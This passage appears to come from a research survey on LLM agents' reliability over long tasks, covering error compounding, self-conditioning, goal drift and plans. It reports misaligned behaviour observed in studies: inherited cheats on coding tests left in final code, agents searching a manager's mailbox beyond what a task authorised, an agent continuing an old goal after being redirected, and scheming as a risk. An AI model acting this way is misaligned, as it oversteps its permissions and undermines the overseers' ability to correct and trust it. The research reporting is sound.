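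Hiding reflections from an agent can help, perhaps because the agent's diagnosis of its failure is sometimes wrong. In one shopping task, the agent without reflections tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Reflection made the other agent more consistent in following its explanation of the failure, but that explanation was wrong, and the agent was still failing on its sixth attempt.

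Some agents no longer need to be told to reflect. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) added an instruction to reflect to a modern coding agent that sets up engineering simulations. The agent could already run its work and repair errors, and it solved 106 of 110 tasks with or without the instruction. Four failures left little room for improvement, but the result fits the view that current models do much of this checking unprompted. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that reflection is most valuable for repairing local errors in carrying out a step.

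Huang and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for problems where a model can't easily check its answer, but not for all reasoning. When agents get outside feedback, also having them write a reflection sometimes improves their results and sometimes worsens them.

### What ablations can and cannot show

Removing a component can show that a system's score depended on it, as in Reflexion's programming tests, but a newer model may do the same work without it. The result also depends on what replaces the component, since a random plan or a poor summary can make the original plan or summary look better than it is.

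None of the five original studies directly measured goal drift or systematically tested whether agents contradicted themselves. They scored completed tasks, correct answers, items found or believability. The clearest sign of drift was an incidental observation in Smallville. Isabella, the resident who organised the party, kept accepting other residents' suggestions, including a Shakespeare reading that did not suit her character. She later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. She had memory, reflections and plans throughout. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training had made her too agreeable, but her memory may have contributed by retrieving other residents' suggestions. To separate the two causes, they would have had to rerun the simulation without memory and count how often residents' interests changed.

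## Experiments on agents that reread their own mistakes

An agent's record of its work includes its mistakes, and the agent rereads that record before each new step. If rereading mistakes leads to more of them, a longer record could make the agent less consistent. Researchers test this by editing the history given to a model and measuring what the model does next.

### The compounding-error formula

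Arguments about long tasks often start from a simple model, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out as a formula. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*. Suppose also that *p* never changes, that an error at one step has no effect on later steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing *H* steps without an error is then *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *H* gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

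*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(*s*) is −0.693. At *p* = 0.99, ln(*p*) is −0.01005, so the agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Halving the error rate, to *p* = 0.995, roughly doubles the length to about 139 steps. A higher success rate requires much shorter tasks. At *p* = 0.99, the agent has a 90% chance of completing about 10 steps.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They point out that small gains in step accuracy are very valuable because they greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

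Real agents break the formula's assumptions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can affect the next. Recovery lets an agent handle longer tasks than the formula predicts. Dependence between errors can make results better or worse than predicted. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs are error-free, but the bad runs are worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that in long chains of reasoning, errors became more likely with depth, and an error at one step raised the chance of an error at the next.

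### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and replies with the new total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without thinking first.

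All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall was not just the result of carrying an early mistake forward. The same models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns, but had trouble doing both while keeping a total.

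The fall could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused part of the fall. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

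Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is fairly likely. They compare it to drift towards "a personality that makes errors", which is close to what we would expect from the role-play view.

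Thinking before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models. With thinking turned on, they were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than to continue text, or because the scaffold deleted their earlier thinking, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which protects a model from its past mistakes but also keeps it from benefiting from past correct answers. Asking non-thinking models to reason step by step was not enough, and Gemma3 models that did so still got worse as the planted errors increased.

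### Checking each answer or forgetting old ones

Sinha and colleagues tried to reduce errors by telling models to re-examine the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, then collapsed sooner than they had without the instruction because the checking filled their context windows. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

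A sliding window, which gives the model only its most recent turns, worked better, and Gemma3-12B kept going for longer as the window got shorter. A shorter window removed more of the model's mistakes without removing anything it needed, because the next total can be calculated from the latest total and the dictionary. Few real jobs can be done with so little of the history. The library agent's third session depends on the librarian having said "closing time" in the first, and a short window would drop that along with the mistakes.

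Other researchers break tasks into steps that an agent can do without remembering the earlier ones. *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating steps from one another improved reliability on long puzzles more than just shortening the context did. But an agent that can't see earlier steps can't repair errors in them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) deals with this by splitting the work into the smallest possible pieces and adding error correction. By the formula, an even chance of finishing a million steps requires no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps, so the method depends heavily on correction. It also requires knowing in advance how to divide the task.

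### A written counter

A running sum is a state that the model updates in its replies. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether writing down a simpler state keeps that state accurate. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it wrote a line with a count of the records so far, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied word. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies, including any mistakes, stayed in its history.

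The model wrote the right count in all 8,000 steps of its 20 runs, and did so again on a second machine. It did worse at recognising duplicates, which required remembering codes from up to 300 records earlier. Its error rate on duplicates rose from about 2 in 1,000 steps before step 200 to 11 in 1,000 afterwards, partly because only the later steps included the most distant repeats. The count was much easier to maintain than Sinha and colleagues' running sum, because the model only had to add one to the number on the previous line.

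Serval then placed extra text before each record. The results for the counter were as follows.

| Text before each record | Length of run | Runs with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 steps | 0 of 20 |
| Irrelevant prose and made-up codes | 400 steps | 20 of 20 |
| A list of the codes already seen | 400 steps | 20 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text alone | 200 steps | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and an exact reminder of the count | 200 steps | 0 of 20 |
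| Irrelevant text and neutral text as long as the reminder | 200 steps | 19 of 20 |

The irrelevant text had little or no effect on the addition of the two numbers, so it did not confuse the model about everything. The list of codes is more worrying for designers of memory systems, because it was accurate and relevant but helped with one part of the task and harmed another. It cut duplicate errors to about a quarter of the earlier rate on the main test machine, but it also broke the counter, typically by step 18. In a smaller test of eight runs, repeating the rules before every record led to a duplicate error within 25 steps in each run.

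In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines, about halfway through a run of 200 steps. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, even though the jump was visible in its history. The instructions had asked the model to carry the count forward, so continuing from the last line was a reasonable way to follow them and may not show a failure to check for errors. When the software stated the correct count before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

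A single reminder was less reliable. Serval gave one after the first mistake in the 15 runs where irrelevant text had caused errors in the counter. The model never returned to the right count in five of them, and it recovered but later relapsed in four. It stayed correct to the end in only four. The model's own wrong lines were still in its history, and it often followed them instead of the one correct statement.

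The reminders worked partly because they came from software that always had the right number. A progress file written by the agent could contain the same mistake as the agent's other output. Ordinary code could supply a correct count of records, but no such code exists for most of what a progress file holds, such as whether a feature does what the librarian wanted. The experiment also used only one small model on one artificial task. It supports keeping important state in an outside record and showing it to the model often, provided something other than the model keeps that record accurate.

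Results from longer tasks are similar. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model run MD5, an algorithm that computes a file's digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would complete all 196 without error only about 14% of the time. According to Serval, the model's mistakes included losing track of the round number, which was not written down. In the survival game *ASIWorld* (2026), progress counters seemed to keep agents on track through long loops, but agents sometimes missed final steps that had no counter.

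### A model's earlier replies in ordinary conversation

Mistakes in a chat are less clear-cut than arithmetic errors. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models answer messages from 350 real conversations, varying how much of the earlier conversation they saw. One version kept the full history. Another kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder. Others kept only the latest exchange, reduced each reply to one sentence, or removed all the history. GPT-5 then compared the answers.

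Omitting the replies modestly lowered the quality of the answers but left them about as focused on the topic. One-sentence summaries often worked as well as the full history or better, while removing the history entirely was clearly harmful. One reason, unrelated to mistakes, is that about 36% of the users' messages made sense on their own, so the models could answer them without the history.

The full history did cause some errors. Huang, Choshen and colleagues use "context pollution" for cases where a model relies too much on its earlier replies and carries their errors or habits into new ones. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it found pollution in 104 (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. The most common type, with 39 cases, was intent override, in which the model sticks to an earlier reply although the user has asked for something else. Incorrect code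 carried over from earlier replies accounted for 30 cases, and false facts for 27. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug.

To test whether length caused the mistakes, Huang, Choshen and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All mistakes of these three types disappeared. This result is weaker than it looks, because a model can't carry over old code that is no longer there, but it does show that not every long history produces these mistakes.

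GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering in these tests, so reasoning does not prevent every kind of error caused by an earlier reply. A model could safely ignore its old answers in the running sum, but in a conversation it has to identify which parts of its earlier replies still apply, and it can get this wrong.

Omitting a model's replies works only when the user's messages contain everything the task needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this on agents that handle telephone customers' technical problems. Three models solved 68% to 79% of the tasks with the full history, but none without their earlier turns. The results of their tool calls appeared only in those turns, so the agents repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

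### What a scaffold should keep

A full log lets errors spread that a curated record would leave out. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a method in which a second model curates the record by working out what the user wants, checking the assistant's work against it and rebuilding the context. On a set of database problems whose details the user revealed gradually, this raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%. The method worked only if the second model extracted the requirements from the user's messages alone. When that model could also see the assistant's replies, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% that the assistant scored without help. Telling the second model to ignore the replies didn't solve the problem. Faithful summaries didn't help either, because they preserved the assistant's errors. In the customer-service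 tasks, no version of the method beat keeping the full history.

Deleting a mistake from the context can also lead an agent to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) that had just made a failed tool call. With the call and its error message in the context, the probability of choosing the same call again from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. In actual runs, however, deleting the attempt led to the most repetition, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the failure. The tendency to copy weakened with size even among these small models, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones.

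A mistake can also keep causing errors after it is removed from an agent's history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. These models got 51% of the next few entries right, and 66% when a note identified the mistake and gave the right value. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to say that the agent had already saved the right value, accuracy on those entries fell from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still in the grid, and the models had less reason to go back to it.

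Besides being true, the note had the advantages of appearing as a message from the user and stating that work remained. A second test by Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether an action had taken effect. After a database change failed, agents completed 45% of tasks when a message reported the failure and 28% when it reported success.

For the library agent, this suggests a progress file with an entry such as "the expiry code compares times in different time zones; not yet fixed". A full log would also contain several failed versions of the code, which the agent could imitate. A tidied record might mention only that the expiry code exists, and the next session would build on it without fixing the bug. None of these experiments tested such a file in a complete scaffold over several sessions, so this design is only a reasonable guess.

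### Agents that can check their work

In the running sum, the model gets no sign that its total is wrong. Working agents usually get some feedback, such as an error message, a failed test or the wrong page on the screen. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents recovered without help from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the desktop recoveries took no more than two steps, and half of the web recoveries took no more than three.

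Recovery on this scale changes the formula's predictions considerably. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, only (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of its steps leave a lasting error. With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.55, the length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to about 154, assuming that repairs take no extra steps. Duan and colleagues found that among runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Some of this gap probably reflects difficulty, since harder tasks are likely to produce more errors that agents can't fix.

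Realistic tasks also show signs of self-conditioning, though the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs annotated by other researchers for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require web research and tools), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it has no better idea, not because the mistake is in its history, and researchers can't tell which without editing the histories.

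An early error can spread even when the model is no less accurate at each later step. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, the most common long-range error was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from earlier. To fix this, the agent has to check its earlier work. More reasoning about the current step would not help, and neither would hiding old replies if the wrong result is saved in a file.

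Agents are least likely to reread their mistakes when nothing prompts them. Most of the agents in *ASIWorld* eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they lost details of earlier instructions when no error drew attention to them. If the library agent writes "places expire after 72 hours" in its progress file, the program will run and any tests based on that file will pass. In every later session, the agent will treat the wrong rule as settled unless it also has the librarian's original words about closing time.

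## Experiments on drift from an assigned goal

Goal drift is harder to measure than mistakes in a running sum. Each total is right or wrong, but an action can look reasonable even when the agent is drifting from its goal. Researchers have therefore built simulations with two competing goals, where every action visibly serves one or the other.

### A simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a portfolio at a fictional firm called Apex Capital. The standing prompt assigned a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received a budget, read the news and bought or sold shares. One group of shares served the assigned goal and another served a competing goal, so money spent on one goal couldn't serve the other. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude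 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and each setting ran with 20 random seeds, which varied the messages the agent received.

In one setting, the agent faces 30 quarters of pressure from news articles about rivals doing better and emails in which investors complain about the fund's direction. No message tells the agent to change its goal. If it starts to drift, it also receives articles praising its new strategy.

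Another setting gives the agent a temporary goal meant to serve its real one. The agent must maximise profit until the firm manages $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions. Nobody tells it when the firm reaches that figure, so it has to check. The temporary phase lasts up to 64 quarters, and the researchers score the ten quarters that follow. This tests whether an agent comes to treat a means as an end. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted, in their example of keys and chests, that a written goal would prevent this.

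The score for drift through action compares each run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no temporary goal:

drift through action = aligned share of the budget in the baseline − aligned share in the test

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

Drift through inaction is measured only when the agent has to switch goals. It is the share of the final portfolio still in the temporary goal's stocks, minus the same share in the baseline. For example, an agent that ends with 30% of its portfolio in high-emission companies, against 5% in the baseline, scores 0.25. An agent can spend every new budget correctly and still get this score because it never sold the stocks it already had.

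Such scores work because the simulation allows only two goals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that evaluators have no standard criterion for goal drift outside the simulation, and that drift is hard to distinguish from reasonable adaptation to new information.

### What made the agents drift

When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. With profit as the goal, their scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With emissions as the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

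This drift nearly disappeared when the agent received a stronger statement that it had a "one and only goal" and should completely ignore the other one. The reduction was statistically significant for every model and both goals. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A fund manager told to maximise profits could reasonably think that angry investors matter too, unless the instructions rule that out.

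The stronger statement was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Every model drifted more often through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right shares after the switch but kept more of the old ones when the temporary phase had been longer.

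Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to state their goal at the end of the runs that combined a temporary goal with pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini gave a wrong one in a large majority of runs, even though the assigned goal was in its prompt throughout.

### Length or imitation

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the goal and the decision, and also fills the context with examples of the agent pursuing something else. To test the effect of length alone, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so distance from the goal statement explains little of the drift.

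Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would stop using its tools and get the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. The researchers conclude that agents drift mainly by matching patterns in their context, which resembles self-conditioning. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they call this evidence "only suggestive". The test is also weak because an agent that produces nonsense has stopped working altogether, rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal as a drifting agent does.

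In a third test, models continued each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out the temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's history. Most of these differences were not significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues made this kind of swap the centre of *Inherited Goal Drift*. They ran the trading simulation on five models from 2025, two of them both with and without thinking, using ten seeds and an explicit goal statement. Their score depends on the agent's current position:

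drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned money − misaligned money) / total budget

An agent with everything in the right shares scores 0, one with an even split scores 0.5, and one with everything in the wrong shares scores 1. The score isn't cumulative, so an agent that returns to its goal can get back to 0. Figures from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Under 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while drift in all the newer models stayed at or close to zero. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and many continued in the same direction. Every takeover after pressure continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so anything unusual about that run could have affected the results.

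In the tests where newer models took over after a temporary goal, GPT-4o mini first completed the temporary phase and ten more quarters. In the goal reversal test, each model continued from its own history. After it had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the standing prompt to make emissions the goal, without announcing the change.

In the triage tests, the agent orders the queue in a simulated emergency room. Its assigned goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but it also receives reports of deaths and warnings of bad publicity, as pressure to put the sickest first. Drift is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the highest possible number of such pairs.

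| Test | Models that recovered or switched | Models that did not, or not reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, takeover after pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with or without thinking |
| Trading, takeover after a 16-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | All others |
| Trading, takeover after a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 | All others |
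| Trading, goal reversal | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with or without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking |
| Triage, takeover after pressure | All others | Qwen3-235B |
| Triage, takeover after a temporary goal | All others | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Recovery was easier in triage, perhaps because sorting a queue involves fewer tools and choices than managing a portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 recovered in every test.

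How well a model obeyed the standing prompt did not predict these results. When a user message directly contradicted the assigned goal, both GPT-5 models kept to the goal in every run. Qwen3-235B kept to it the next most often, although it was among the worst at resisting drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they switched reliably in the reversal test.

### Why thinking was not enough

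In Sinha and colleagues' running sum, thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models. Thinking was less reliable in the goal-drift experiments. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the reversal test, where the model kept buying oil companies without thinking, but with thinking wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell them. But when the thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from GPT-4o mini after pressure, they usually identified the right goal and then had trouble pursuing it.

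The difference may arise because a model could ignore its earlier answers in the running sum, whereas in the trading simulation its earlier purchases stayed in the portfolio and it had to sell them to return to its goal. After the 32-quarter temporary goal, most models spent each new budget correctly but did not sell the old shares. In one run, Qwen3-235B described two such shares as "prime candidates for sale" and then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

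Unclear instructions can produce the same behaviour. The prompt in *Inherited Goal Drift* stated that the budget included money already invested. When the researchers removed that sentence, GPT-5 mini no longer recovered fully after taking over, although it still seemed to understand its goal.

### Handovers in coding and teamwork

Coding tools let users change models in the middle of a task, so agents often inherit another model's history. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model take over bug fixes from a weaker one and measured how much of the gap between the two models' success rates the takeover closed.

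| Models | Full history | Edited files only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 84% |

Removing the history had the opposite effect when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. The weaker GPT model kept 79% of the stronger model's advantage when it received the full history and 53% when it received only the files. These figures measure bug fixing rather than drift, but they fit the idea that a model tends to continue in the direction of the history it receives, whether good or bad.

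Misconduct can also persist when one model takes over another's work, even with the models of late 2026. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, gave models sessions in which a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. Five leading models passed 97% of the tasks when they started the work themselves and 81% when they took over. Takeover pass rates ranged from 98% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5. In coding, the five models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. The cheat was still in the final code in 44 of those failures, often after the model had pointed it out.

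### When resisting drift is a risk

An agent that never drifts can still do harm if its goal is bad. In the triage simulation, an agent with a perfect score puts an insured patient with a minor injury ahead of an uninsured patient who is dying. Drift-resistant agents could also be harder to correct. According to *Inherited Goal Drift*, they could be more dangerous if they are deceptive, because agents' inability to hold a goal for long currently limits that risk. Arike and colleagues similarly argue that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, is more dangerous if the model can follow that goal coherently over a long period.

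The reversal test is a mild example of the correction problem. When the researchers replaced the profit goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without thinking, kept pursuing profit. It was probably continuing the pattern in its history, and the test provided no evidence that it was defending a goal of its own. But a user trying to redirect the agent would face the same difficulty either way.

### Reminders and the equilibrium model

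If drift kept growing, long conversations would always end badly. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that it settles at a stable level instead. At each turn, they compare the model under test with GPT-4.1, which sees the original goal and the same conversation. The distance between them, *D*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two models' predicted probabilities for the next token differ. It is zero when the predictions are identical. In simplified form, their model is

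next *D* = *D* + *g*(*D*) + noise − effect of any reminder

where *g*(*D*) is the systematic change from one turn to the next. If *g* is negative when *D* is high and positive when it is low, *D* moves towards an equilibrium. To estimate where that is, Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line, change in *D* = *a* + *bD*. The change is zero when *D* equals −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at 20.4.

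Reminders that restated the goal lowered this estimate to 17.6. They also lowered GPT-4.1's estimate from 1.8 to 0.6, but Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The paper nevertheless describes the downward shift as consistent.

The clearest measurements come from a test in which models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. The models received reminders at turns 4 and 7. Another model scored how well their replies matched the customer's profile and goal, from 1 to 5.

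| Model | Average *D* without reminders | With reminders | Reduction | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 7.5% | 2.84 to 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 6.5% | 2.86 to 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 11.8% | 2.69 to 3.42 |

The reductions in divergence are modest. The paper also mentions reductions of up to 30%, which these averages do not support.

The fitted lines are weak evidence for a force that pulls drift back. If *D* varied randomly around a fixed average, the slope would be near −1, as it was in the baseline runs of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44. On that fitted line, any deviation from the equilibrium would change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so *D* would never settle. There is better support for the finding that divergence did not keep rising, though only for short conversations. Distance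 from GPT-4.1 may also reflect differences in style that are unrelated to the goal.

A reminder helps most if an agent has lost sight of its instructions, but agents can also drift while remembering them. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models develop research proposals under fixed limits while a user kept asking for more novelty and more components. The models could restate the limits almost perfectly when asked. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the limits correctly but still stretched or broke at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Every model's rate was higher with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Most cases under the Opus judge were stretches rather than clear violations, but human raters also found violations more often under pressure, in 36.6% of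 proposals compared with 7.7% of those written in one go.

Pausing twice to review the brief reduced the problem for some models but not others. Kruthof also found that the equilibrium model only partly fitted. Adherence to the limits levelled off after the second turn, but the proposals kept getting more complicated.

### Drift in agents with rules files, plans and memory

The agents in both trading studies had a standing prompt, tools and a growing history, but neither study tested memory files or planners. Arike and colleagues list the simplicity of their agents as a limitation. Other studies use aids more like those of working agents, though few isolate the effect of a single aid on drift.

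Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, put a rule in a coding agent's instruction file and gave the agent 12 requests in a row, with arguments against the rule in the code's comments. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a fresh security check, and the comments contained arguments for security. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The model showed little drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The same model had recovered well after pressure in the trading simulation, so resistance to one kind of pressure may not carry over to another. The rule was in the standing prompt throughout, so the drift wasn't due to a missing record. But the study had no comparison without the file, so it can't show how much the file helped.

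Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested an agent on a puzzle game with and without a store of plans, which ordinary code compiled and the agent consulted before acting. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had the store, but its abandonment score without the store was 1.00, the maximum. This does not settle whether the store prevents drift, because the score measures departure from the plan that the full system would have made, and an agent that never sees a plan can hardly follow it. The result also comes from one game and only two usable runs without the store. The agent did not complete a level in any of the 52 runs, with or without the store.

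A planner can also reduce drift by making the agent less effective, since an agent that does less has fewer opportunities to overstep. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents go beyond what a task authorises, such as by searching a manager's mailbox to improve a routine email. With the most capable models, agents did so in 43% to 61% of runs. Adding a planner lowered the rate, but it also sharply reduced the share of tasks that agents completed without overstepping.

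More elaborate records aren't necessarily better than simple ones. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested a system that keeps a structured record of the user's current goal against plain recaps that used as many model calls and tokens, and found no clear difference over 125 cases. Giving the agent an exactly correct record did improve results, which suggests that accuracy matters more than format.

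Another approach is to have a second model supervise the agent and intervene when it strays. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* reports that a supervisor without special training raised scores on seven sets of questions by an average of 1.84 points, and a trained one raised them by 6.66 points. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor lowered performance, while the trained one raised it by 5.34 points. These scores measure correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the agents drifted less.

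Memory can itself cause drift. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made tool use worse in every model tested, while neutral ones had little effect. A progress file could similarly carry drift from one session to the next. If the library agent drifts into tidying old code for a session and records "continue the clean-up" as the next step, the next session will start with an empty context window and that instruction.

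## Experiments that add, remove or change a plan

A plan specifies what an agent should do next as well as what it should achieve, so it might keep the agent on course when a goal alone doesn't. Two large experiments from 2026 tested this. In one, researchers altered a plan that a scaffold's designers had written into the standing prompt. In the other, agents wrote their own plans and researchers checked whether the agents followed them. A designer's plan is usually a general routine that the model may already know from its training, whereas an agent writes its own plan for one particular task, often before it has seen much of the situation.

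### A designer's plan for fixing bugs

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. Its standing prompt contains a four-phase plan: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that shows the bug (reproduction), change the code (patch) and run tests on the change (validation). The scaffold does not enforce this plan.

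Four models attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each model attempted them under eight settings, for about 16,000 runs in total. The settings were the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase missing, two with extra phases, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps.

To measure how closely an agent followed its plan, Liu and colleagues combined three fractions. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the run. Order is the largest number of phases that the agent first reached in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent does something the plan doesn't include. The score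 is the cube root of their product:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent spent four steps writing and revising a test before it looked at the code. It first reached reproduction at step 1, navigation at step 5, patch at step 8 and validation at step 10. The run includes all four phases and nothing extra, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Three of the four phases are in the right order, so order is 0.75. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three values, which is about 0.91, a high score even though the agent did not fix the bug.

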